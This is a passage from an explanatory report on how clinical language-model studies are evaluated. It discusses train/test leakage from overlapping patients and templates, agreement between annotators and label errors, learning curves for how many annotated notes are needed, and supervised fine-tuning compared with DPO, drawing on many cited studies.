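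Splitting by author puts all of a clinician's notes in either the training set or the test set. In the 500-note example, the developers could place every pharmacist's note in the test set. The model would never have seen the "Medication review" heading in training and would have to find the side effects from the clinical text. A large drop in recall would suggest that the original model had relied on the heading, although pharmacists' notes might also be harder for other reasons. Small projects often have too few authors for this, and the clinicians' names may have been replaced in de-identified datasets.

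Splitting by date trains the model on older notes and tests it on newer ones. This is closest to how a hospital would use the model, on notes written after its training. But patients return, so a date split can still leave one person's notes on both sides. *Large Language Model as a Universal Clinical Multi-task Decoder* (2024) describes a related problem in predicting death in hospital, where the answer is the same at every point of an admission, so a label from early in the stay reveals the later ones. It therefore splits by date but keeps each admission whole, though two admissions of the same patient can still fall on different sides.

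Whether a patient split is the fairest test depends on how the model will be used. If most of the notes the model will process come from patients it trained on, some overlap between training and test patients is realistic. A hospital that wants to use the model on new patients needs to test it on patients it has not seen.

### The Manitoba study

*Using Natural Language Processing to Identify Adverse Drug Events* (Katz, Dhankar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost the same task as the 500-note example, using family-practice notes from Manitoba, Canada, about patients aged 55 or over. To find enough side effects, the team searched pharmacy records for patients who had started a second drug of the same type within 30 days of the first, then picked the last note written before the switch. Two pharmacy students labelled 1,085 notes from 998 patients, and 355 recorded a side effect. The students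 also counted side effects that the doctor had not recognised as such.

The team split the notes at random, 868 for training and 217 for testing, with 71 positives in the test set. They compared nine approaches and ran each with five random seeds. Some approaches fine-tuned BioBERT or BlueBERT, while others used FollowIR, a model with seven billion weights, which received instructions but no training on the Manitoba notes. One of the FollowIR approaches was a "causes" pipeline, in which a language model listed possible causes for each symptom and FollowIR judged whether a drug had caused it. The team tried most approaches on both the original notes and versions that a language model had rewritten into a standard layout.

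The best F1 score was 72.5 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 62.4 to 81.8. To get it, the team used GritLM, a large language model, to turn each rewritten note into a list of numbers, then trained a small classifier on those numbers without fine-tuning GritLM. The interval is wide enough to include the average scores of six of the nine approaches, one of them an untrained model.

The split was by note, and 18 patients had notes on both sides, accounting for 18 of the 217 test notes. Katz and colleagues scored every approach again without them:

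| Approach | Trained on Manitoba notes | F1, all 217 notes | F1, without the 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GritLM and classifier, rewritten notes | Classifier only | 72.5 | 74.5 |
| GritLM and classifier, original notes | Classifier only | 70.3 | 71.1 |
| BioBERT, rewritten notes | Yes | 69.5 | 70.3 |
| BlueBERT, rewritten notes | Yes | 67.5 | 68.8 |
| BlueBERT, original notes | Yes | 64.4 | 64.9 |
| BioBERT, original notes | Yes | 59.8 | 61.5 |
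| FollowIR, rewritten notes | No | 63.8 | 65.2 |
| FollowIR, original notes | No | 61.7 | 63.4 |
| "Causes" pipeline, rewritten notes | No | 60.3 | 61.2 |

If the models had memorised patients, removing these notes should have lowered the scores, but every score rose slightly. That rise means little, because the untrained approaches, which had never seen the training notes, gained 1.35 points on average, against 1.18 for the trained ones. The 18 removed notes seem to have been a little harder than the rest. Only four of them recorded a side effect, a smaller share than in the whole test set, and F1 tends to be lower where positives are rarer.

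The check could not have found much even if the models had memorised every patient. Based on the best model's average precision and recall, removing the 18 overlapping notes would have lowered its F1 by only about 1.5 points even if memorisation had let it answer all of them correctly, while the interval is 19 points wide. Copying a patient's training label would not have worked well either, because only two of the four overlapping patients with a positive test note also had a positive training note.

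The result is good evidence that patient overlap did not inflate the Manitoba scores by much, mainly because there was so little overlap. It reveals little about how the same models would perform on a dataset like Vanderbilt's, which has so many notes per patient that a random split by note would put nearly every test patient in the training set too. Katz and colleagues defend their split because the model will judge single notes, but they also call a patient-level split the cleanest choice for larger datasets.

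Two other findings suggest that the scores may not generalise well. The pharmacy search raised the share of positive notes to 33 percent, but the team calculates that if fewer than one note in 1,000 recorded a side effect, the best model would raise about 14,300 false alarms for every 74 true cases, a precision of about 0.5 percent. When notes described swelling caused by amlodipine, the language model that listed causes consistently ranked heart failure and kidney problems above the drug.

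### Where stricter splits lowered the score a lot

The largest drops come from other kinds of medical data. Young, Gates and colleagues (2025), in *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, reviewed 44 studies, most of them using brain scans. Some researchers had shuffled the image slices that make up each scan before splitting the data, so slices of one brain landed in both the training and test sets. One team in the review tried both methods on the same dataset and got 94 percent accuracy when they split by slice and 66 percent when they split by person.

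Alzheimer's scans are close to the worst case for this kind of leak. Each person contributes many nearly identical images with the same diagnosis, so a model can get the diagnosis right by recognising the person. *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* shows the same problem in EEG recordings from people with and without depression. A classifier trained only to identify individuals, without their diagnoses, separated the two groups perfectly once the researchers looked up the diagnosis of each person it named.

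The effect can also be large when the answer varies within a group. In *Limits of Predicting Colorectal Cancer PDX Engraftment*, Liu, Krohn and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether a piece of a patient's bowel tumour would grow when implanted in a mouse. They had 1,007 attempts from 381 tumour samples and 328 patients. They measured the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUC was 0.68 when they split the data by attempt and 0.55 when they kept all attempts from a tumour on the same side of the split. Grouping by patient also gave 0.55, and training on earlier tumours and testing on later ones gave 0.58.

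The team implanted 254 samples exactly twice, and the two attempts had different outcomes for 80 of them. Memorising a tumour's earlier result would often have given the wrong prediction, but it was right often enough to make a nearly useless model look moderately good.

Liu and colleagues also tested leakage from preprocessing separately. Filling in missing values and choosing the predictors using all the data before splitting by attempt raised the AUC only from 0.684 to 0.691. Choosing features on the full data inflated performance far more in the simulations by Vabalas and colleagues, probably because some of the random features there matched the labels by luck, whereas Liu and colleagues chose ten predictors from a modest list of clinical facts.

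### Re-splitting text

Text datasets can also leak badly, although a written note identifies a patient less directly than a scan does. Elangovan, He and Verspoor (2021), in *Memorization vs. Generalization*, studied AIMed, a set of biomedical texts in which a model must decide whether two proteins interact. One sentence may name several proteins, and each pair is a separate example, so a random shuffle can put the same sentence into both the training and test sets with different pairs marked. BioBERT's F1 fell from 77.9 percent with a random split to 64.4 percent when all examples from one document stayed together. For two older kinds of network, it fell by 13 and 14 points. Side-effect extraction can have the same structure, since a sentence that lists two drugs and two symptoms yields four drug–symptom pairs.

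They also give a simple way to look for overlap before training anything:

1. Count the words in every example, leaving out very common ones.
2. For each test example, find the training example with the most similar counts.
3. Average these best matches over the test set.

Measured by shared three-word sequences, the average similarity between test and training examples in AIMed was 73 percent with the random split and 21 percent when each document was kept entirely in one set. Because the method doesn't account for meaning, it scored "good movie" and "it's still not a good movie" as a perfect match in a set of film reviews, and it could do the same with "rash after penicillin" and "no rash after penicillin". A high score is a reason to read the matching notes, but it doesn't prove a leak, because a large and varied training set will naturally contain something similar to most new examples.

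Rawat, Weng and colleagues (2020), in *Entity-Enriched Neural Models for Clinical Question Answering*, re-split clinical notes to remove overlap between the question templates used in training and testing. Their main dataset, emrQA, contains questions generated from templates, such as "What is the current dose of" a given drug. They compared two splits, both of which kept the training and test notes apart. In one, the training set included every template. In the other, it included 70 percent of the templates for each kind of question, and the test used only the rest. With unseen templates, ClinicalBERT's F1 fell from 82.3 to 74.8 percent when it had to find the answer within one sentence, and from 72.5 to 65.5 percent when it had a longer passage. On a second dataset, about drugs and their side effects, F1 fell by 3.5 and 1.9 points.

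Some of that drop may come from having less training data. Removing the test templates also cut the emrQA training set by a third, from 198,118 examples to 133,589, and models trained on less data usually score lower. The stricter test better reflects hospital use, because doctors will phrase questions in their own ways.

Splits that put examples from the same patient or document in both the training and test sets inflate scores more when each patient or document contributes many examples, when a model can easily recognise that those examples belong together, and when they often share an answer. The inflation would be greater for a classifier of smoking status than for one of side effects, because a patient's smoking status rarely changes between notes, while a side effect may appear in only one.

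### Rotating seven conversations

Some datasets are so small that the number of items matters more than the choice of split. *Evaluating Fine-Tuned LLM Model For Medical Transcription* uses seven Finnish conversations between patients and health workers, all acted by students. The team used seven-fold cross-validation, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 (eight billion weights) on six conversations at a time and testing it on the seventh. Each run made only 18 updates to the model.

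The authors compared the model's text with a human reference in three ways. BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences match, averaged 0.12. ROUGE-L, based on the longest sequence of words that appear in the same order in both texts, averaged 0.50. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meaning, averaged 0.82. They conclude that the model is ready for downstream use.

Rotation ensures that the model never trained on the conversation it was being tested on, and it gives some idea of how much the scores vary, with ROUGE-L ranging from 0.32 to 0.58. Treated as seven independent results, these scores give a 95 percent interval for the mean of roughly 0.41 to 0.58. The true uncertainty is probably larger, since any two runs shared five of their six training conversations. The authors also write that cross-validation reduced overfitting, but it only measures how a recipe performs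 and doesn't change what the model learns.

The file names also show that the conversations came from three groups of students, which contributed three, two and two conversations. Whenever the team held one out, at least one other conversation from the same group stayed in training, so the model could have learned that group's way of talking or writing. Holding out a whole group at a time would test this but give only three results.

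The study lacks a more basic comparison with the same model without fine-tuning, which it lists as future work. Until someone runs that comparison, the 0.82 could come almost entirely from what Llama learned in pretraining, and rotating the seven conversations cannot settle the question.

### How often studies get the split right

Young and colleagues found that only 2 of the 44 Alzheimer's studies met all three of their standards, which were avoiding leakage, testing on independent data and adjusting for factors such as age and scanner type. More studies met the leakage standard, with 27 confirming that they had split by person. Those 27 reported an average accuracy of 78.5 percent, compared with 97.1 percent for the six studies with a high risk of leakage. These averages come from different datasets and methods, so they are weaker evidence than the single study that scored the same data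 with both kinds of split. Young and colleagues also report that the share of high-risk studies fell from 67 percent in 2016–2019 to 10 percent in 2022–2023, but the earlier period contains just three studies.

*Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* gives a more favourable picture, rating 85 of 91 studies at low risk of leakage. These ratings rely on what the studies reported, and the paper acknowledges that they could have missed subtler leaks.

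Published reviews of clinical text studies contain less information about leakage. Kayira, Elyazori and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Processing of Clinical Notes for Cancer Research and Patient Care*, covered 226 studies published up to March 2024. The typical study used 838 training documents and 300 test documents, nearly all the splits were random, and 21 studies tested their system on outside data. The review doesn't report how many studies kept the patients in the training and test sets separate. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology*, which covers 23 studies of newer models for kidney medicine, found that studies often described their data and data handling incompletely.

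The second of these reviews scored its studies against TRIPOD-LLM, a checklist for medical papers about large language models. Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025) published it as *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*. It has 19 main items and 50 subitems, and 14 of the main items and 32 of the subitems apply to every kind of study. Under the checklist, authors should describe the sources of their training, tuning and evaluation data separately, explain any preprocessing, and give the dates of the oldest and newest text in the data. Those dates help readers judge whether a model's pretraining data could have included the test material.

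TRIPOD-LLM governs what authors report, so a study can follow it and still split its data by note. It helps with leakage by letting readers see how the data were split and judge the consequences. Besides describing their split, Katz and colleagues published the number of overlapping patients, the number of positive notes from those patients, and every model's score with those patients excluded.

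## Studies of agreement between annotators

A stricter split changes which notes go into the test, but researchers still score the model against labels that people made. If two clinicians would label the same note differently, the score depends partly on who labelled it. Researchers can measure this effect by having several people label the same notes independently.

### How a team makes its labels

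Annotators usually start with written guidelines that define each label, practise on a small batch, and rewrite the guidelines where they disagreed. In *Adverse Event Extraction from Discharge Summaries* (2025), agreement between annotators on a detailed set of labels rose from an F1 score of 0.53 in the pilot to 0.70 in the test set after the team refined its guidelines. The annotators' extra practice may explain part of the rise.

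In *Multilingual Evidence-Based Question-Answering for Stroke Discharge Summaries*, one clinician labelled each report because physicians were scarce, and two annotators worked independently on only 10 reports. Their final answers matched on 92.1 percent of the 443 questions that both answered. On another 139 questions, only one of the two thought the question relevant and answered it. Counting these as disagreements lowers the agreement to about 70 percent.

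In double labelling, two or more people label every note independently, then settle their differences by discussion or by having a third person, often a senior clinician, adjudicate. Three annotators used discussion for 300 patient records in *Enhancing diabetes risk stratification through natural language processing*. *Large Language Models Using Clinical Text in Pediatrics* reports that 26 of 33 studies that scored language models against human labels on children's records used more than one annotator. Clinicians made the labels in 22 of the studies, and trained non-experts such as medical students made them in 10. Discussion and adjudication both leave a single label per note, so the finished dataset doesn't show which notes the annotators disagreed on.

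The guidelines also define what the label means. In *Clinical sentiment analysis of ICU notes*, five doctors read 300 intensive-care notes and judged whether the writer of each note believed that the patient was improving. A dying patient could therefore be correctly labelled "improving" if the note was optimistic. Definitions of a drug side effect vary too. The Manitoba students counted side effects that the doctor had not recognised, so they would probably have marked "amlodipine stopped, ankle swelling settled" as a yes, while a team that counted only side effects identified as such in the note would mark it as a no. A model trained on either team's labels would learn that team's definition, and some of its answers would be marked wrong on the other team's test.

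### Cohen's kappa

Two annotators who guessed would still agree on some notes by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two clinicians label the 100 test notes of the 500-note example, each marking about 30 percent as side effects:

| | Second clinician: side effect | Second clinician: none |
|---|---|---|
| First clinician: side effect | 22 | 8 |
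| First clinician: none | 7 | 63 |

The two annotators agree on 85 of the 100 notes. If each had assigned their yeses at random, both would have said yes to about 9 percent of notes (0.30 × 0.29) and no to about 50 percent (0.70 × 0.71), so the expected agreement is 0.58. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.64, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

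There is no settled view of what counts as a good kappa. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) gives one scale on which 0.64 is "moderate" and another, for Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two annotators, on which it is "substantial". Kappa also depends on how common the label is. If each clinician marked only 5 of the 100 notes as side effects and they agreed on 94, kappa would be just 0.37, because they would have agreed on about 90 by chance. Sylolypavan and colleagues also cite a study in which clinical annotators looking for pneumonia in chest X-ray reports had a kappa of 0.085.

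### Errors in the test labels

Some disagreements come from a slip by one annotator, so the dataset will contain wrong labels. For a yes/no task, the accuracy that a test reports is

measured accuracy = 1 − m − e + 2b

where m is the share of notes the model gets wrong, e the share with a wrong label, and b the share where both are wrong. In that last case the model and the label match, because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer.

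Suppose a model is right 95 percent of the time and the labels are wrong 10 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, b, the share of cases where both are wrong, is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, and the model appears to be 86 percent accurate. A perfect model would score only 90 percent. Researchers have estimated a similar ceiling for models that assign ICD codes, the standard codes for diagnoses.

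When cases are rare, label errors can lower a model's measured recall much more than its accuracy. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 had a disease, and a model that classified every one correctly. They scored it against labels that included every true case but also wrongly marked 900 of the healthy patients (10 percent) as having the disease. The model identified 1,000 of the 1,900 labelled cases, so its recall appeared to be 53 percent. In the 500-note example, where 30 percent of notes are positive, the same kind of error would lower a perfect model's measured recall to about 81 percent.

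Correcting the labels in real test sets has had effects of very different sizes. In *Evaluating Encoder and Decoder Models for Extended Clinical Concept Recognition*, a recheck of 200 Japanese case reports found label errors in only 8. In *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models*, correcting the labels on eye photographs raised a model's measured recall for diabetic eye disease from 79.6 to 92.1 percent.

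An extreme case is MedCalc-Bench, a public test of whether models can work out medical risk scores from patient notes. Its labels were calculated from values that GPT-4 had extracted. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, had five copies of a newer model recompute each answer and concluded that at least 27 percent of the test labels were probably wrong or impossible to compute. Physicians then worked out 50 of the most disputed answers. The original labels matched theirs 20 percent of the time and the recomputed ones 74 percent. Leading models scored 16 to 23 points lower against the original labels than against the recomputed ones, though part of that gap could come from mistakes that the tested models share with the model that recomputed the answers.

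### When the model learns the annotators' errors

Errors in the test labels usually make a good model look worse, but they can make a model look better than it is if it has learned the annotators' mistakes from the training notes. If the annotators in the 500-note example habitually answered no when a note did not name the drug as the cause, and this made 10 percent of the labels wrong, a model that had learned the habit and made no other mistakes would be wrong on the same notes. In the formula, m, e and b would all be 0.10, and the model would score 100 percent. The better model from the calculation above, which is right 95 percent of the time, would score about 86 percent.

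Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, tested the effect of labelling errors on tweets whose words experts had labelled by part of speech. They replaced up to 20 percent of the expert labels with wrong answers from crowd workers, fine-tuned a model on the result, and scored it against both the altered labels and the expert ones. As the more realistic kinds of human error increased, the score against the altered labels appeared to rise, while the score against the expert labels fell steadily. With random errors, the score against the expert labels stayed high. Human mistakes tend to fall on particular kinds of text, so a model can learn their pattern, whereas random mistakes have no pattern to learn.

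Ye and colleagues tested how the choice of labels affects training in medicine. They trained two copies of a model with eight billion weights by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that match the label. One copy learned from the original MedCalc-Bench labels and the other from the recomputed ones. On the 50 physician-checked questions, the first scored 38.4 percent and the second 51.9 percent. Those questions were chosen from the ones where the two sets of labels differed most, which widens the gap. On all 887 test questions with recomputed labels, the gap was 8.7 points. This comparison also favours the second copy, because the test labels came from the same process as its training labels.

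### Eleven consultants and eleven models

Differences in annotators' judgement can change a model's decisions even if no annotator makes a careless mistake. Sylolypavan and colleagues asked 11 intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital to grade the same 60 patient records from A (stable) to E (severely unstable), using six values such as heart rate and the dose of noradrenaline. They trained a separate model on each consultant's grades and ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from a Swiss hospital. Half of these records came from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the last hour before a patient died.

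The models often graded the same patient differently. The average kappa between pairs of models was 0.255, with a range from −0.01 to 0.48. They agreed less about patients who were later discharged (Fleiss' kappa 0.17) than about those who died (0.27). One consultant had given grade E to 10 percent of the Glasgow records and another to 1.7 percent. Their models gave it to 11.2 and 1.5 percent of the Swiss records, so each model applied its own consultant's threshold there too.

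Taking a majority vote of all 11 consultants did not help much. The model trained on those labels had an F1 score of 0.25 for discharge and death. Restricting the vote to consultants whose grades a model could predict well raised the score to 0.44, which is still poor. One reason may be that the consultants graded how ill the patients were rather than predicting what would happen within the hour. The study can't show how large the effect would be for a fine-tuned language model, because it used random forests, which average many simple decision trees, and trained them on only 60 rows of numbers.

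Outside medicine, *Investigating annotator bias in comment quality and incivility classification by formal education* trained classifiers on about 13,000 online comments labelled by people of different educational levels. Each classifier did best when tested on labels from the group that had labelled its training data, with F1 scores above 0.9, even though agreement within groups was poor (0.29 to 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa). The cross-validation design may have inflated the F1 scores, but they show that a model can score highly on labels that its annotators disagree about.

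When annotators both write and label the examples, a model can learn their style. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) reports a model that failed to generalise to examples from annotators whose work was not in its training data. In MedNLI, a medical dataset, a model can use the writers' habits to predict the label.

### A fine-tuned model against a second annotator

The usual evidence for "human-level" performance is a comparison between the model and a second annotator. In *Human level information extraction from clinical reports with finetuned language models*, Liu, Lian and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on four sets of reports, with 95 to 391 training reports in each. The first annotator's labels served as the correct answers. The second annotator, a medical student trained for the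 task, labelled the test reports using the same written instructions as the model. A report counted as correct only if every field matched the first annotator's.

| Reports | Test reports | Average kappa between annotators | Second annotator, exact match (%) | Fine-tuned Llama, exact match (%) | Non-inferiority margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast pathology | 294 | 0.87 | 75.5 | 91.5 | 6.3 |
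| Kidney pathology | 72 | 0.78 | 83.3 | 87.5 | 13.5 |
| Prostate MRI | 130 | 0.88 | 83.1 | 91.5 | 8.2 |
| Bone marrow pathology | 218 | 0.54 | 85.8 | 89.4 | 5.9 |

A non-inferiority test checks whether the data rule out the model being worse than the student by more than a chosen margin. The model passed on all four sets. Liu, Lian and colleagues calculated each margin from the size of the test set, so the smallest set had the loosest margin. On the kidney reports, a model could have been 13 points worse than the student and still have counted as non-inferior. This made little difference to the main result, because the model scored higher than the student on every set, although its lead on the kidney reports was only three reports out of 72. The figures in the table come from the most successful of three ways of organising training. A single model trained on all four sets together scored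 73.6 percent on the kidney reports.

"Human level" here means that the model reproduced the first annotator's answers at least as well as another trained person, a medical student, did. The researchers say they did not mean that the model was equivalent to a specialist. The model also had an advantage because it had learned from labels made in the same first round and could pick up that round's conventions, including any mistaken ones.

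The scores are hard to interpret, as a rough calculation shows. If the two annotators were equally accurate and rarely made the same mistake, they would agree on a report about as often as both were right. Their 83.1 percent agreement on the prostate reports would then mean that each was right about 91 percent of the time (0.91 × 0.91 ≈ 0.83). A perfect model would score about 91 percent against the first annotator, and the fine-tuned model scored 91.5. On the breast reports, the same reasoning gives 87 percent for a perfect model, but the fine-tuned model again scored 91.5. Either the first annotator was more accurate than the second, or the model had learned to repeat some of the first annotator's mistakes.

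Evidence suggests that the student's mistakes explain part of the gap. The researchers reviewed the disagreements between the two annotators and attributed 48.7 percent to human error and 39.4 percent to ambiguous reports. In many of the errors on the breast reports, the annotator missed a lymph node mentioned deep in a long text. GPT-4, which was not trained on the first annotator's labels, also scored higher than the student on three of the four sets. To separate accuracy from imitation, a senior clinician would have to settle the disputed answers without knowing who gave them, and the researchers would then have to score both annotators and the model against the settled answers.

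### Mistakes that annotators share

Even that design would miss an error that everyone makes. The instructions for the kidney reports list oncocytoma as a cancer, although pathologists class it as a benign tumour. A student and a model that both followed the instructions would agree on every oncocytoma, and kappa would be high, but a researcher using the database would count too many kidney cancers. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) calls such errors systematic because they push the labels in a consistent direction, and warns that they can distort later analyses even when agreement is high.

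Language models that help with labelling can share mistakes too. In *A Semi-Automated Annotation Workflow for Paediatric Histopathology Reports Using Small Language Models* (2026), two models gave the same wrong answer in 14 percent of cases, so a team that accepted every answer on which the models agreed would have accepted these errors. For *Digital Registrar*, two pathologists edited labels drafted by a language model and reached a kappa of 0.84. They relabelled 196 cases without the drafts and agreed about equally well, so the drafts had not inflated their agreement. But both could have accepted the same wrong draft in some cases, and comparing kappas would not detect that.

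Dorémus, Russon and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification*, used their models to look for mistakes that double labelling had missed. Two experts had marked the names, places and dates in 3,000 French emergency notes, and a third had settled their differences. The researchers then reread the notes in which the models had found identifying details and the experts had found none. Nine of these notes did contain a name, place or date, and correcting the labels barely changed the scores. This check could not find details that both the experts and the models had missed.

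## Experiments on the number of annotated examples

Careful labelling takes so much of clinicians' time that project teams want to know how few labelled notes are enough. Researchers test this by training a model on increasing numbers of examples and finding where its score stops rising. The same experiments show how well a model performs with only written instructions and no examples. As language models improve, teams have to ask whether they should label training notes at all.

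### Reading a learning curve

To draw a learning curve, researchers train the same model on training sets of increasing size, test each version on the same held-out notes and plot score against size. In the 500-note example, the developers could train on 50, 100, 200 and 350 notes and score each model on the 100 test notes. A small training set may happen to contain unusually helpful notes, so careful researchers draw several random sets of each size and average the results.

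Most learning curves rise steeply and then flatten. A plateau means that more notes of the same kind, labelled in the same way, no longer improve this model's score on this test. The model may still not have learned the task. If the pharmacists' "Medication review" heading opens most of the side-effect notes, a model may learn to rely on that heading from a few dozen examples, and the curve will flatten early at a high score. Errors in the test labels can also produce a plateau, because they cap the score that even a perfect model can reach.

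The shape of the curve also depends on how long each model trains. If every model gets three epochs, a model trained on 50 notes receives a seventh as many updates as one trained on 350. Its lower score may then be partly due to too little training, which the developers could fix without labelling more notes.

Researchers often summarise a learning curve by the number of examples at which the score reaches 95 percent of its final value. This can hide a sizeable loss of accuracy. If a model is 90 percent accurate with 10,000 notes, 95 percent of that score is 85.5 percent accuracy, which means 45 percent more errors.

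### Ten diagnoses and 600 documents

Chaturvedi and colleagues at King's College London used learning curves to check whether the usual 200 to 500 documents are enough. They took discharge notes from MIMIC-III, the Boston intensive-care collection, and picked ten diagnosis codes at random, including atrial fibrillation, urinary tract infection and acute kidney failure. For each code, they trained classifiers on 100 to 10,000 notes to identify notes with that code. They drew ten random training sets of each size and tested every classifier on 5,000 held-out notes, which makes their curves steadier than most in clinical research.

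With 600 notes, all ten classifiers reached 95 percent of the performance they had with 10,000. With 100 to 300 notes, they often fell well short.

This experiment is limited evidence about how many notes fine-tuning needs, because the team kept BERT's weights frozen. Like the Manitoba team with GritLM, they trained only a separate classifier, here a random forest, on the numbers BERT produced for each note (its embedding). They also tried training BERT's final layer for the task, but it did worse than the random forest. Full fine-tuning changes far more values, so it might need more notes, or it might make better use of the same ones.

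The labels in this study are billing codes that the hospital had assigned to each admission, and again no clinician labelled the notes for the study. The codes can differ from what a note describes. For example, the diabetes code covers only type 2 or unspecified diabetes "without mention of complication", so a patient with diabetic kidney disease could count as a negative example even if the note mentions diabetes repeatedly. With cleaner labels, the curves might have kept rising beyond 600 notes. The task may also be easier than finding side effects, since a discharge note usually names the patient's main diagnoses.

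To explain why some curves rose faster than others, the team fitted a simpler model to word counts and divided the words into strong and noisy predictors. At 10,000 notes, accuracy was about 0.02 lower for each additional 100 noisy words and about 0.04 higher for each additional 100 strong predictors. These estimates are rough because they come from nine diagnoses, after the team excluded hypertension as an outlier.

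Chaturvedi and colleagues also ranked words by their contribution to the diabetes prediction. "Diabetes", "metformin" and "dm" ranked highest with both 1,000 and 12,000 training notes, but with 1,000 notes the list also included "with", "and" and "hospital". They conclude that the model trained on 1,000 notes had already learned the vocabulary of diabetes and that more data mainly filters out noise.

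This is a good explanation if the extra words were there by chance. "Hospital" may happen to be more common in the diabetic notes of one small sample, and that difference will shrink as the sample grows. But a word can also be correlated with the label across the whole collection. If diabetic patients have longer notes, "and" will appear more often in them however many notes the team adds. More data from the same hospital would then strengthen the model's reliance on the word, and this would improve its score on the 5,000 test notes. The ranking doesn't show which explanation is right. It also seems to describe the simpler word-count model, so the classifier behind the learning curves may have used different features.

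### Curves for fine-tuned models

*Fine-Tuning LLMs on Small Medical Datasets* (2025), by Losch, Büscher and colleagues at the University of Münster, is among the better evidence that a few hundred examples can be enough to fine-tune a language model. They used LoRA to train the eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on summaries from the smoking-status challenge, and evaluated it on the 104 summaries that the organisers had reserved for testing.

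| Training summaries | 0 | 53 | 101 | 201 | 300 | 398 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 32.7 | 41.3 | 61.5 | 85.6 | 88.5 | 91.3 |

The model needed about 100 annotated summaries to match the 60.6 percent that a program always answering "unknown" would score. It improved most between 101 and 201 summaries. With 398 summaries it got only six more test summaries right than with 201, too few to tell whether performance had levelled off. The team trained for a single epoch at every size to avoid overfitting, so the model trained on 53 summaries received very few updates and might have done better with more epochs.

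Their other task was to extract measurements from German reports of heart MRI scans. Llama 3 got every value right in 77 of 100 reports without training and in 94 after training on 300 reports. Of the untrained model's 23 failures, 17 were answers that the team's software could not read because they lacked the expected field names. The trained model had one such failure. Among readable answers, the share with every value right rose only from 93 to 95 percent. Training had mostly taught the model the output format, and a stricter template might have achieved much of the same gain.

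Liu and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama 3.1 outscored a medical student on four kinds of report. They also retrained it on a quarter and on half of their data. It matched the student when trained on 100 breast, 95 kidney, 43 prostate and 72 bone marrow reports. The 95 kidney reports were the whole training set. The other three numbers were about a quarter of the training set, the smallest share they tried, so even fewer reports might have been enough.

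Those counts leave out another 710 labelled reports, which the team used to write the prompts and choose the training settings. The model averaged 89.3 percent with a learning rate of 0.0001, 80.3 percent with 0.00001 and 5.0 percent with 0.001. A team with only 43 labelled reports could not have tested settings so thoroughly. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), a study of text classifiers outside medicine, repeats a warning from earlier research that results from a handful of training examples are optimistic when researchers use a large labelled set to choose the model.

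Other learning curves rise for much longer. In *SynthEHR-eviction*, researchers trained models on up to 10,000 examples, partly synthetic, to classify mentions of eviction in patient records. The macro-averaged F1 of Qwen2.5, a model with seven billion weights, was 0.748 with 200 examples, 0.853 with 3,000 and 0.912 with 5,000. It then fell to 0.850 with 10,000, which the researchers attributed to overfitting. Extra data normally reduces overfitting, but it could have the opposite effect if many of the synthetic examples were similar. The drop could also be due to chance, since Kirouane and Petrocheilos saw a larger gap between runs that differed only in their random seed. Either way, a project that stopped at 600 examples would probably have missed a good part of the improvement.

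### Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation

A team can also get more out of the examples it already has by training on them differently. Nearly all the fine-tuning described so far is supervised, which means that the model sees only right answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. For one pair,

loss = −ln σ(β × (change for the preferred answer − change for the rejected answer))

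where each change is the rise in the answer's log-probability since DPO began, σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a setting that controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. Both changes are zero at the start, so the loss is 0.69. It falls as the model comes to favour the preferred answer more strongly than it did before.

Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, compared supervised fine-tuning and DPO on five tasks with 300 to 4,500 training examples. They used Llama 3 (eight billion weights) and Mistral (seven billion), and always applied DPO after supervised fine-tuning. Each cell gives the score for Llama 3, then for Mistral.

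| Task | Training examples | Measure | No training | Supervised | Supervised, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting urinary infections | 300 | F1 | 0.63 / 0.73 | 0.98 / 0.97 | 0.95 / 0.97 |
| Medical exam questions | 4,095 | Correct answers (%) | 7 / 22 | 28 / 33 | 36 / 40 |
| Summarising discharge notes | 4,500 | Rating out of 5 | 4.11 / 3.93 | 4.21 / 3.98 | 4.34 / 4.08 |
| Choosing who answers a patient's message | 1,300 | F1 | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.58 / 0.52 | 0.74 / 0.66 |
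| Judging whether a message is urgent | 1,300 | F1 | 0.81 / 0.88 | 0.79 / 0.87 | 0.91 / 0.85 |

(For choosing who answers a message, the paper's results section gives Mistral's supervised score as 0.58 and its abstract gives 0.52.)

The infection task supports the view that small datasets can be enough, since 300 examples took both models close to a perfect score. But the task was simple, because a case counted as an infection if the patient had white cells in the urine and urinary symptoms. GPT-4 wrote the cases and physicians edited them, so they probably vary less than real notes. DPO didn't improve the infection score but improved most of the others, using two to four times as much computation.

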